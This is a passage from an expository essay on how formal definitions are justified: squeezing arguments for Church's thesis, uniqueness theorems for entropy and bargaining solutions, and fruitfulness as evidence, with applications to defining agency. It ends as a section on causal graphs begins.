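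Strawson's objection to explication still applies to the step from raw intuitions to a sharpened idea. A theorist can change the subject at that step, and nothing in the later argument would reveal it.

### A squeeze for Church's thesis

In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, Smith (2010) applies the method to computability. The raw idea of what "can be computed" leaves open whether people or machines do the computing and how much time they have. The sharpened idea is what an agent with fixed, limited ability but unlimited time and paper can calculate by following an algorithm (also called an effective method). Smith takes Church's thesis to be that the functions computable in this sense are exactly the recursive ones.

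S is easy to choose. It is being recursive, since a clerk can follow the table of a Turing machine that computes the function.

For N, Smith needs a condition that every algorithm certainly meets. Turing's machines are a poor choice because they assume too much. A clerk doing a long calculation adds scrap paper and throws it away again, whereas a Turing machine has a single tape of fixed shape. Smith turns instead to a much looser model that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii developed in the 1950s. Its workspace is a finite network of cells, each of which holds a symbol and has labelled arrows pointing to other cells. It imposes these conditions:

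- The alphabet is finite, and there is a limit on the number of arrows leaving a cell.
- Each step works on one patch of cells of limited size and replaces it with another patch, which may have new symbols, new cells and new arrows.
- The next patch lies within a limited distance of the last one.
- The list of instructions is finite.

The limits can be different for each algorithm and as high as we like, provided that they stay fixed while it runs. Smith notes that a single step could rewrite a patch the size of a galaxy. This is far more than a clerk can do, but that is not a problem, because N must include every algorithm but can include other things too. Anyone who rejects this bound has to describe an algorithm that breaks one of the conditions. An algorithm with infinitely many basic symbols would break the first, but an agent of limited ability could not tell all the symbols apart.

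We still have to prove that every function computable in this model is recursive. We give each state of the network a code number. Because every step makes only a limited change, a primitive recursive function can calculate the code of the state at any step from the input and the step number. To get the answer, we search for the first step at which the procedure has stopped, then decode the result. This search has no limit fixed in advance, so primitive recursion doesn't allow it, but general recursion does. Therefore, although the model permits unrealistically powerful steps, it computes no more functions than Turing's machines do.

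Smith calls this a proof of Church's thesis, and admits that this is a minority view. He points out that textbooks already accept the proof that some computable functions are not primitive recursive, which uses the informal notion of computability.

### How much of the argument is mathematics?

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar G., in *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, raise three objections to Smith's argument and judge it inconclusive. They dispute some of its assumptions and cite evidence about how agents with limited abilities solve problems. Bringsjord also believes the thesis is false, because he thinks human minds can compute functions that Turing machines cannot.

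*What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) describes an argument Bringsjord has given elsewhere for that belief. The busy beaver function gives the most that a Turing machine with n states can write before it stops, and no Turing machine can compute this for every n. Bringsjord argues that people clever enough to find the value for one n will eventually become clever enough to find it for the next. But Smith's sharpened idea requires the agent's ability to stay fixed throughout the calculation. People who have to keep getting cleverer are not following an algorithm in Smith's sense, so the busy beaver argument, even if sound, does not refute his squeezing argument.

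Timothy Chow made a more general point on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Mathematics can prove things about any exact concept that lies between S and N, but to reach a conclusion about the informal concept, someone has to affirm that it lies between them too. Chow argued that this part of the "proof" is not mathematical. Heck (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, replied that this is so only if "mathematical" means "formal", since mathematicians proved facts about continuity long before anyone defined it rigorously. Heck allowed that the informal notion may need some cleaning up first, which is close to what Smith says about sharpening.

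The two sides disagree mostly about a word. Both accept that someone has to argue informally for the two bounds. A squeeze makes this informal part smaller and easier to attack than it would be if someone just asserted that a definition is right. A critic has to challenge one of two conditional statements, and a good squeeze makes each so cautious that it is hard to deny.

Other researchers have tried to prove Church's thesis from axioms. Gödel suggested in the 1930s that one might list the generally accepted properties of effective calculation and reason from them. Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, did something similar for machines in 1980. He assumed that their smallest parts have a minimum size and that signals have a maximum speed, and derived four principles that allow any number of parts to work at once. He then proved that machines obeying these principles can compute only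 what Turing machines can. Critics have objected that quantum physics violates some of the principles. Wilfried Sieg reduced Turing's analysis of the human clerk to two main restrictions. The clerk can recognize only a limited number of configurations at a glance, and can change only those.

Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that any algorithm satisfying four postulates computes a recursive function. First, the algorithm proceeds through a sequence of states. Second, each state is a mathematical structure, meaning a collection of objects with operations and relations on them, and renaming the objects makes no difference. Third, a fixed, finite description governs every step. Fourth, only undeniably computable operations are available at the start. Without the fourth postulate, an algorithm could begin with a built-in operation that decides which programs halt.

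Boker and Dershowitz report the natural criticism that such a proof "moves the goalpost", since one can still ask whether the postulates cover everything effective. Defenders answer that every proof starts from principles it does not prove. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) object in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* that the case for Turing's axioms appeals to the limits of human memory and perception, which mathematics cannot establish. They find the evidence for the thesis more than sufficient but do not call it a proof. The squeeze also seems to provide more than sufficient evidence without being a proof, and most formal definitions never have support that strong.

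### What a squeeze on agency would need

Neither Kreisel nor Smith applied the method to agency. The following attempt is invented, and serves only to show where the difficulties lie.

For agency, S could be the systems that store a score for every possible outcome, calculate the expected score of each available action and carry out the best one. N could be the systems whose behaviour depends on their surroundings, since it is hard to imagine an agent that responds to nothing. Information theory can make N exact by requiring the mutual information between behaviour and surroundings, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, to be greater than zero. But a weathervane satisfies N and not S, so the required theorem, that everything satisfying N also satisfies S, is false, as it was for "tall".

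One could try to move the bounds together. If N also requires consistent preferences, it excludes the weathervane, but it also excludes someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, who is still an agent. If instead S includes anything that corrects departures from a target, a thermostat is an agent, which many people would deny. Even the original S is disputable, since Jon Garcia's definition excludes a chess program, which does roughly what S describes.

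The squeezing argument for computability succeeded because Smith could greatly loosen the necessary condition N without admitting any new functions, whereas loosening a condition on agency even slightly admits new things. Nobody is known to have found an accepted necessary condition and an accepted sufficient condition for agency that pick out the same things. The examples suggest that the informal idea of agency, like that of validity, has no definite boundary for two such conditions to share.

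To apply a squeezing argument to agency, a theorist would first have to sharpen the informal idea. Turing settled most questions about what to include in computation by describing a human clerk, but agent theory has no agreed equivalent. The theorist would also have to decide whether agency is a matter of behaviour or of mechanism. Church's thesis is about which functions an algorithm can compute, so two different procedures count as the same if they give the same answers. But suppose a large table lists, for every situation, the action that a score-maximizing program would choose. The table and the program behave identically, though the table contains no scores and calculates nothing, so only a squeezing argument about mechanism could distinguish them.

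A narrower concept than "agent" might be more promising. Kreisel's argument succeeded for first-order logic but would have failed for logic in general. Similarly, someone could ask which strategies a player with a fixed amount of memory can follow in a given class of games. That question specifies the player's abilities, as Turing specified the clerk's, so there is some chance of finding bounds that everyone accepts.

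## What does it show when a few axioms allow only one formula?

When nobody can find matching upper and lower bounds on a concept, a theorist can still list axioms that its formal version should satisfy and try to prove that only one formula satisfies them. Some of the best-known examples come from information theory and economics.

### Reasons as equations

Wentworth argues against ad hoc definitions using an analogy from Shimi, which suggests why uniqueness might matter. The reasons for a definition are like a system of equations, and the definition is like a solution to it. If there is only one solution, anyone who accepts the reasons must accept the definition. If there are many, the reasons give no ground for trusting the one the theorist picked, or for expecting it to behave like the informal concept in new situations.

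Wentworth illustrates this with a fable about measuring how much one variable, X, tells us about another, Y. Early statisticians adopt the square of Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is zero when the variables are independent, as it should be, but so are the squared correlation of e^X and e^Y and countless other formulas. A telephone company then needs a military code whose visible signal contains no information about the message. Its engineers design a code with zero correlation between the two, but the enemy can still read the messages.

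For example, suppose the signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the secret Y is X squared. The correlation between them is exactly 0 because the positive and negative signals cancel out, but anyone who sees X can find the secret by squaring it.

In the fable, the engineer Claude Shannon proposes mutual information instead. This is the average number of bits needed to communicate Y, minus the number needed when the receiver already knows X. Y equals 1 two times out of three, and an efficient code for a long run of such messages uses about 0.92 bits for each. A receiver who knows X needs no bits, so their mutual information is about 0.92 bits. Wentworth argues that, with a couple of approximations, only one formula fits this description in terms of bits saved.

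The engineers could also have patched their test by requiring zero correlation for X squared, e^X and so on. One reader of Wentworth's essay observed that doing this for every function of X and every function of Y would be equivalent to requiring zero mutual information. The fable is still weaker evidence for the exact formula than it seems, because the code needs only a measure that is zero exactly when the variables are independent. The square of mutual information would have worked just as well, so the case for the exact formula depends on the bits saved.

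Another reader asked why the reasons should pick out a single definition. Wentworth replied that an equation can specify a whole sphere, and that this is fine if the concept is the sphere. The mistake is to choose one circle on it for no reason.

Mutual information doesn't miss links the way correlation does, but it counts links that no one can use. Suppose someone picks a random 128-bit number X, computes 256-bit cryptographic hashes of X and X + 1, and then deletes X. A cryptographic hash scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards. The two hashes share very nearly 128 bits of mutual information, since in principle the first one reveals X, but in practice nobody could find the connection. For someone designing a code, this is an error on the safe side, but modern ciphers rely on the kind of difficulty that mutual information ignores.

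*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures how much X improves the best prediction of Y when the observer can use only a certain set of predictive models. If the set contains every possible model, the result is Shannon's mutual information, under which processing a message can never add information about its source. With a smaller set, decrypting a text increases the usable information in it, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. It sounds right both that decryption adds information and that processing never does, but no single formula can satisfy both principles, so a theorist has to decide which to drop.

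### Shannon's axioms

The real Shannon published his theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). It includes a uniqueness theorem for entropy, a measure H of how uncertain we are about an outcome when we know only the probabilities. (Mutual information is the entropy of X plus the entropy of Y, minus the entropy of the pair.) Shannon thought it reasonable to require three things:

1. H changes continuously with the probabilities.
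2. If all outcomes are equally likely, H is larger when there are more of them.
3. If we split a choice into two successive choices, H is the uncertainty of the first plus the uncertainty of the second, weighted by how often the second occurs.

For instance, we can choose among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 by first tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, we take the first option. If it lands tails, we choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The third axiom then requires H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

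Shannon proved that the only formula meeting all three requirements is H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the constant K just sets the unit. The proof begins with equally likely outcomes. A choice among eight of them is the same as three successive choices between two, so it has three times the uncertainty. Together with the second axiom, this kind of scaling leaves only the logarithm. For unequal probabilities, imagine drawing one of six balls, of which three are red, two blue and one green. Drawing a ball amounts to choosing a colour and then a ball of that colour, so

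log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1,

which makes H about 1.46 bits. The same method works for any probabilities that are fractions, and continuity covers the rest.

A later version by the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin has four axioms, as Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, explains. The first three require that entropy is continuous, that it is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and that adding an impossible outcome changes nothing. The fourth does the work of Shannon's third. Many rival entropies keep the first three and change only the fourth. Two of the best known have a parameter q, which can be any positive number except 1:

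- **Rényi entropy:** log(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q)
- **Tsallis entropy:** (Σ pᵢ^q − 1) / (1 − q)

The Rényi and Tsallis entropies both approach Shannon's entropy as q approaches 1. For the coloured balls and q = 2, the Rényi entropy is about 1.36 bits and the Tsallis entropy is about 0.61.

Rényi entropy still adds up for independent systems. *On the uniqueness theorem for pseudo-additive entropies* (2017) points out that it has the same chain rule as Shannon's and differs only in how it averages the uncertainty left after the first choice. Tsallis entropy weights a second choice by its probability raised to the power q. In Shannon's example with q = 2, the second choice gets a weight of 1/4, although it occurs half the time. With the same q, two independent fair coins therefore have an entropy of 0.5 each but 0.75 together.

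*Axioms and uniqueness theorem for Tsallis entropy* modifies Khinchin's list and proves that only the Tsallis formula satisfies the new version. So Shannon's formula isn't the only one with a uniqueness theorem. In terms of Wentworth's reply, the first three axioms describe something like the sphere, and the fourth picks a point on it.

Shannon wrote that his own theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and served chiefly to make his later definitions plausible. He said the "real justification of these definitions" would "reside in their implications".

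*On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* (Amigó, Keller and Unakafova, 2022) reports that the best code assigning a string of binary digits to each outcome has an average length of at least the entropy in bits and less than one bit above it. For the ball colours, the code words 0, 10 and 11 have an average length of 1.5, just above the entropy of 1.46. This is a reason to weight the second choice by its ordinary probability, because a sender who repeats the process many times sends digits for that choice exactly as often as it occurs.

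Other entropies suit other uses. Rényi entropy approaches the min-entropy as q grows, and the min-entropy depends only on the most likely outcome. Suppose half of a website's users choose the same password, and the rest choose at random from about a million others. The Shannon entropy is about 11 bits, the same as for a random choice among about 2,000 passwords, yet an attacker's first guess is right half the time. The min-entropy is 1 bit, which correctly describes that risk.

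Korbel also derives Shannon's formula without axioms, by counting the ways many independent items can be distributed among the available states. Strongly interacting systems require a different count and can have a different entropy. Tsallis entropy has a parallel derivation that replaces ordinary multiplication, factorials and logarithms with versions that depend on q. Korbel notes that the physical meaning of this derivation depends on whether anything in the system corresponds to the altered operations. Without such a link, the derivation only recovers the q that was put into the arithmetic.

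### Two unique ways to divide a gain

In 1950 John Nash gave axioms for bargaining between two people. Each possible agreement gives each person a score, or utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that consistent preferences over gambles determine such scores, apart from the choice of zero and unit. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks an agreement for every possible problem.

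Three of Nash's bargaining axioms are mostly undisputed, according to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026). No other agreement should be better for both people than the chosen one, a symmetric problem should have an equal outcome, and changing the unit of one person's score should make no difference. Nash added a fourth axiom and proved that the only rule satisfying all four is to maximize the product of the two people's gains. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth axiom and proved that only a different rule satisfies the new set. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could gain.

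Suppose the scores can be any u₁ and u₂ with u₁ + u₂ at most 100 and u₂ at most 50, and both people get 0 if they fail to agree. Nash's rule gives (50, 50), where the product of the scores reaches its maximum of 2,500. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both people the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 100 for the first and 50 for the second. The largest possible fraction is two thirds, so the outcome is about (66.7, 33.3).

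Nash's fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the choice stay the same when other agreements are removed. Without the limit of 50 on the second person, the problem would be symmetric and the outcome would be (50, 50). The limit removes some agreements but leaves that one available, so the outcome must stay the same. *A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods* (2014) calls this the most controversial of Nash's axioms. Someone who rejects it can point out that the limit halves the second person's best possible result, which might reasonably weaken that person's claim.

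Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement is monotonicity. If the first person's best possible score stays the same, and the second person can now get at least as much as before at every score for the first, the second person should not end up with less. Nash's rule violates this. If new agreements are added to the example so that the boundary runs in a straight line from (50, 50) to (100, 45), Nash's rule picks (100, 45), and the second person loses 5 even though their options have improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises the second person's score from 33.3 to about 45.8.

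Each rule therefore has an awkward case, and each has a theorem showing that it is the only rule satisfying a plausible list of axioms. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) supplies a third list. The only rule that satisfies it rescales each person's scores so that their best possible score is 1, then maximizes the sum. Nash's independence axiom is incompatible with the rest of that list, so the paper uses a weaker version that both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfy. It also checks that dropping any one axiom lets in another solution. This check is useful because it shows that every axiom is needed to single out the rule, so rejecting any one of them would matter.

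*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) weakens Nash's independence axiom and obtains a class of rival rules that return sets of outcomes. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) describes another rival, under which both people fall equally short of the best outcome they could hope for. That rule would give (75, 25) in the example.

Evidence from outside the axioms is harder to find for bargaining solutions than it was for entropy. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* cites experiments in which people preferred something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. This is evidence about what people find acceptable, but a theorist asking what ideal bargainers would do could fairly set it aside. In 1953 Nash modeled the negotiation itself and arrived at his own solution again, but other models of the process lead to other solutions.

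Uniqueness theorems don't settle which axioms agent theorists should accept. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies agents who cooperate at a distance because their own decisions are evidence about what similar agents will do. Its author compares the axioms and judges the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule less suitable for that setting. The theorems show which principle the author would have to defend to support that judgment.

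### A requirement that nothing meets

Sometimes no formula can satisfy a plausible requirement. *The Design of Entropic Quantifiers of Correlations and Their Application To Sufficiency* (Carrara and Vanslette, 2019) points out that Shannon gave no derivation of mutual information like his theorem about entropy. The paper derives it from the principle that the amount of correlation should change only when a transformation requires it. It also lists existing alternatives, including the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which Reshef and colleagues proposed for finding relationships in large data sets. To score a grid laid over a scatter plot, one estimates the mutual information from the share of points in each cell and divides by the largest value such a grid allows. The MIC is the highest score among all permitted grids.

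Reshef and colleagues claimed that the MIC is "equitable", meaning that it gives similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different types, and that mutual information is not. They supported this with simulations but gave no exact definition. Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, defined a measure as equitable if, whenever y is some function f(x) plus noise, the score depends only on the squared correlation between y and f(x), whatever f is. They proved that the only measures that satisfy this definition give everything the same score.

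A simplified version of the proof lets x be 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and sets y equal to x. We can describe the data as f(x) = x with no noise, which gives a squared correlation of 1. We can also use a function that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 3 and 2, and call the differences 0, −1 and +1 noise, which gives a squared correlation of 0.25. The data are the same, so the measure has to give the same score in both cases. Kinney and Atwal repeat this with any reversible function, and every level of noise gets the same score.

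The proof counts a fixed shift at each point as noise, which few people would do. If noise must average zero at every x, the data determine f, and the condition becomes satisfiable. One can then measure the share of the variation in y that the average of y at each x accounts for. But this measure misses some relationships. When X is −1, 0 or 1 and Y is its square, the average of X is 0 whatever Y is, so the measure gives a score of 0 for how well Y predicts X. Changing the requirement in this way therefore brings back the failure that made correlation unsuitable for the code.

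Kinney and Atwal also traced Reshef and colleagues' simulation results to the way mutual information was estimated. For continuous variables, mutual information is infinite for every noiseless relationship, so the variation that Reshef and colleagues reported between such relationships must have come from the estimate. When Kinney and Atwal used 5,000 data points instead of 250 to 1,000 and smoothed the estimate less, the pattern reversed, with mutual information following the squared correlation closely, though not exactly, and the MIC depending on the shape of the function.

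Their proposed replacement, self-equitability, requires x and f(x) to have the same score with y if x affects y only through f(x). Mutual information meets this condition, but the MIC doesn't. However, any measure that never increases when someone processes the data meets it too, including the square of mutual information, so this condition alone does not single out a formula.

Later work has mostly aimed for approximate equitability. *An improved algorithm for the maximal information coefficient and its application* starts from the premise that perfect equitability does not exist, and compares how closely three versions of the MIC approach it on 13 kinds of relationship. This is reasonable for a practical tool, but it means equitability no longer defines what the tool measures.

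### Where the doubt goes

TurnTrout, who writes about AI alignment, recommends uniqueness proofs in *math that clicks look for two way correspondences* because they split one large question into smaller ones. A critic can ask whether we need each axiom and whether its formal statement is right, instead of whether the formula captures the concept. TurnTrout's example is the mistaken first guess that we gain information about a hypothesis when its probability rises. Astronomers who believed Newton's theory should have become less confident in it when they learned of Mercury's odd orbit, but it would be strange to say they had lost information. Anyone who writes down "information is never negative" as a requirement will notice the mistake sooner.

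A uniqueness theorem thus moves doubt about the formula to the axioms, which people can examine one at a time. Some of the doubt also moves to the choice of inputs, which is less visible. Shannon's entropy is a function of probabilities alone, and that choice, made before any axiom applies, leaves out the observer's computing power and how far apart the outcomes are. Another reader of Wentworth's essay gave the example of a whole number from 1 to 10. Learning whether it is odd or even gives one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. When estimating the number, the first fact reduces the average squared error only from 8.25 to 8, while the second reduces it to 2. No change to Shannon's axioms would capture this difference, because the two facts split the probabilities in the same way.

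An axiomatic measure of agency based only on behaviour would have the same kind of limitation. Whatever its axioms, it could not distinguish the score-maximizing program from a lookup table that reproduces the program's behaviour.

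## Does success on problems a formalism was not built for show real insight?

Shannon justified entropy more by its implications than by his uniqueness theorem. Many people defend a formalism in a similar way, usually by calling it fruitful. People use "fruitful" for several signs of success, some of which deserve more trust than others.

Important theorems may follow from a definition even though nobody wrote them into it. The definition may solve a problem that its author was not working on. Other researchers may also reuse it, which can mean anything from building on its theorems to borrowing its vocabulary.

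Unexpected consequences and solutions to outside problems are hard to achieve without real insight. There is no reason to expect a definition fitted to known cases, like the one of temperature that exempted steel and then tile, to be right about the next case. If a definition has no real connection to its concept, and its answers to new yes-or-no cases are like coin tosses, its chance of getting ten new cases right is 1 in 1,024. Reuse is much easier to achieve without insight, since people may adopt a definition because it is famous or easy to teach.

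That calculation assumes that the cases are new to the theorist and independent of one another. The successes also have to matter, and Carnap's criterion does not ensure this because it only counts laws.

### The Legendre symbol

In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, the philosopher Jamie Tappenden suggests picking out the consequences that matter by whether they help to explain why something is true. He says mathematicians judge significance this way in practice, and his main example comes from number theory.

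For two different odd primes p and q, we can ask whether some square number leaves the same remainder as p when divided by q. For 5 and 11 the answer is yes, because 16 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 11. The answer is also yes if we swap the primes, because 11 and the square 16 both leave remainder 1 when divided by 5. By the law of quadratic reciprocity, the two answers agree unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they disagree. They disagree for 3 and 7, because no square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, but 7 and the square 4 both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3.

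Mathematicians found this astonishing, because dividing by one prime seems to have nothing to do with dividing by another. Carl Friedrich Gauss found eight proofs, and one list now has 221 that use different techniques. Much of this work tried to explain a law that mathematicians already knew was true.

The Legendre symbol is a piece of notation that makes the law shorter. We write (n/p) for a number that is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p, −1 if no square does, and 0 if p divides n exactly. The whole law then becomes one equation:

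(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

This looks like a trick, because it moves the law's several cases into the definition. Tappenden points out that we could "unify" the theory of milkshakes with the theory of Saturn in the same way, by inventing a word that means "milkshake or Saturn". The symbol does shorten proofs. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slightly generalized version of it to reduce the eight cases in Gauss's first proof to two, but a notation that was merely convenient could do that too.

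Tappenden answers that mathematicians can investigate whether the Legendre symbol is natural, as they investigate other mathematical questions. One good sign is that the symbol of a product equals the product of the symbols. For example, no square leaves remainder 3 or 5 when divided by 7, so 3 and 5 each get −1. Their product, 15, leaves remainder 1, as the square 1 does, so it gets 1, which is the product of −1 and −1.

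The stronger evidence came from attempts to find similar laws for cubes and higher powers. These required new kinds of number, and nearly two centuries of work led to Emil Artin's general reciprocity law. It centers on a function called the Artin symbol, which depends on the number system and the prime under study. In the quadratic case, the Artin symbol becomes the Legendre symbol.

Tappenden admits that anyone can construct a general function that has a given one as a special case, and that most such generalizations are uninteresting. This one is interesting because the theory around it explains the connection between otherwise unrelated primes, and links it to the geometry of dividing a circle, complex analysis and several kinds of algebra. He therefore uses the results of further research to distinguish discovering a natural concept from inventing a convenient one. The form of the definition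 does not settle which it is, since a clumsy list of cases can still describe something natural.

The usual definition of an ordered pair is an example of a convenient invention. Mathematicians can define the pair (x, y) as the set {x, {x, y}}, but *Two definitions of 'definition'* points out that {x, {x, {y}}} would work just as well. The definition only has to make two pairs equal exactly when their first members match and their second members match, so studying the particular set teaches us nothing more about pairs.

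Further research can also show that a familiar definition was not the best one. Schoolchildren learn that a prime is a number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Among the positive whole numbers, an equivalent definition is that a prime is a number greater than 1 that divides a product only if it divides at least one of the factors. The two definitions differ among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. There 2 still counts as prime under the first definition, because its only divisors are ±1 and ±2. But it fails the second, because it divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), without dividing either factor. Number theorists now use "prime" for the second property, because the most important facts about primes depend on it. So two definitions that agree in every case studied so far may still differ in others.

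Unlike a definition of agency, the Legendre symbol never had to match an informal idea. Tappenden's kind of evidence can show that a definition picks out something worth studying, but a theorist who calls that thing "agency" still has to justify the name.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is a good example of a formalism in agent theory with unexpected consequences. It studies how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements, such as a claim about a remote digit of π, before it has had time to prove or refute them. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A theorem prover publishes theorems day by day, while traders, which are programs with limited running time, buy and sell shares. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make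 unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This criterion implies convergence, calibration and self-trust (relying on future probabilities more than present ones), though none of these is part of its definition. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. Roughly the same reasoning gives calibration, because a trader could profit from statements that cost 30 cents but proved true 80% of the time.

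Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer program can produce such prices. They had to require that traders respond continuously to prices, because otherwise a statement such as "my price today is below 50 cents" might have no stable price. The same restriction allows the reasoner to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which was one of their goals.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner that assigns probabilities to logical statements. It presents a program designed to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proves that ten others follow. This is impressive, but the ten are not independent successes. For instance, the theorem that the reasoner learns to expect statements from an efficiently generated list of theorems is a special case of a theorem about learning frequencies. Some of the results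 were also foreseeable, since philosophers already knew that a ban on sure-loss bets leads to the laws of probability. Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no computable limit on how long that is.

The record on outside problems is weaker. An obvious next step was to build an agent that uses these probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected score. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that this fails, for reasons connected with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their own theory, partly inspired by logical induction, uses an auction. Hypotheses recommend actions and bid the reward they predict, and the winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. The agent learns to prefer a sure payment of 0.6 to a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π, provided it cannot predict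 the digits. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. The idea of making hypotheses compete for money carried over, but the theorems about probabilities did not carry over directly.

Other researchers have used logical induction less than its reputation suggests. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, proposes it for programs that read each other's code and need to estimate what the other will do before they can prove anything. But *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes a different approach because it aims to reason from arguments about a particular quantity, whereas a logical inductor learns from which methods have done well so far.

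Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study the closely related problem of assigning computable probabilities to statements of arithmetic in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They say they are still unsure how to define a computable probability that learns logically, and they do not cite *Logical Induction*. They also argue that a probability we can compute only in the limit, without knowing how close we are, is useless to finite beings. That criticism is fair for a logical inductor's limiting prices, but its prices on any given day are computable.

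A different construction can give similar guarantees. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves calibration for a predictor that averages over many hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. This predictor also competes with a large class of rivals, so this kind of competition may matter more than the details of the market.

### Reuse can be fashion

As Shannon's information theory became popular, people considered applying it to many other fields. In 1953 *Fortune* magazine compared it to relativity, although Shannon had asked the writer to tone the comparison down. According to *TMI*, a biographical chapter about Shannon, invoking the theory was often a shortcut to research funding, and one paper proposed applying it to birdsong. In 1955 the chairman of an engineers' group on information theory asked whether the group should extend its interests to fields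 such as management, biology and psychology.

Shannon replied with a short editorial, "The Bandwagon" (1956), warning that "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy, do not solve all our problems". He thought some applications in other fields were promising, but said that establishing them took hypotheses and experiments and was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain".

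His warning suggests a way to separate real reuse from fashion. If a later result still stands without the formalism's theorems, the formalism contributed only vocabulary. The proof that a code's average length cannot be less than the entropy does depend on the formalism, since there is no result without the formula. A paper that merely describes birds as communicating in noise would lose nothing if the theorems were removed. Many citations of the good regulator theorem, a result about whether a controller needs a model of what it controls, are therefore weak evidence that the theorem is deep.

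Interest driven by fashion also fades. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that most papers published on the subject through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work, but that Shannon's original theorems were still of primary importance.

A formalism's success may support only a narrower idea than its name implies. Robert Fano, a colleague of Shannon's, disliked the term "information theory" because the theory is about the transmission of information. The theory's success with codes is strong evidence that Shannon understood transmission, but much weaker evidence that entropy measures what people mean by "information" in general.

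### People remember the successes

Mathematical definitions sometimes prove useful on problems they were not made for, but we can't tell whether this is common or very rare, because nobody keeps a list of the definitions that never found a use. Defenders of pure mathematics like to mention that Greek geometers studied the ellipse many centuries before Johannes Kepler used it for the orbits of planets, and that Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry of curved spaces before Albert Einstein needed it.

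The same worry applies to a single formalism. Suppose theorists try a thousand worthless definitions, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten new cases right. About one will succeed by luck, and it will probably be the only one people hear about.

One reply is to keep testing. A worthless definition that succeeded on ten cases by luck is no more likely to succeed on the next ten than any other worthless definition, so selection cannot easily explain continued success. The Legendre symbol did well by this standard, as mathematicians kept finding that it belonged to larger theories.

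It also helps to count the failures, which Garrabrant and colleagues reported unusually openly. Of their 17 properties, the program lacks three: becoming certain of a general law after seeing all its instances, running efficiently, and directing effort to the questions that matter for a decision. The first is incompatible with properties the program does have. They call the results on two more unclear. They chose the list themselves, so it isn't a random sample, but it is much better evidence than a list of only the twelve successes would be.

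### Fruitfulness comes late

A theorist who has to choose a definition today can't wait two centuries to see whether it proves useful. Even the definition's inventor may not know which of its properties matter. Topologists used homology, a way of detecting holes in shapes, before anyone wrote down axioms for it in the 1940s, and the axioms greatly clarified the subject.

But some of the evidence arrives much sooner. Leonhard Euler found the law of quadratic reciprocity from examples, decades before Gauss proved it, and anyone could have checked at once that the Legendre symbol of a product is the product of the symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues proved their ten further properties in the paper that introduced the criterion. A theorist can also apply a definition in a wider setting early on, where rival definitions that seemed equivalent may turn out to differ, as the two definitions of "prime"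 did.

These early tests can show which definition deserves more work, but coming up with a definition still depends on understanding the subject. Theorists also need to set aside some known cases at the start, because if they use every case to adjust a definition, they have none left to test it on. Someone defining agency could, for example, develop the definition on people and chess programs, then test it on companies and bacteria.

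## How did causal graphs make the idea of cause precise?

Early in the twentieth century, some eminent thinkers decided that science could do without the idea of cause. By the 1990s, researchers had a formal version of the idea that they could calculate with, and people have since applied it to problems its inventors did not set out to solve. Agent theorists can learn from both this success and the objections that remain.

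### Why cause seemed beyond mathematics

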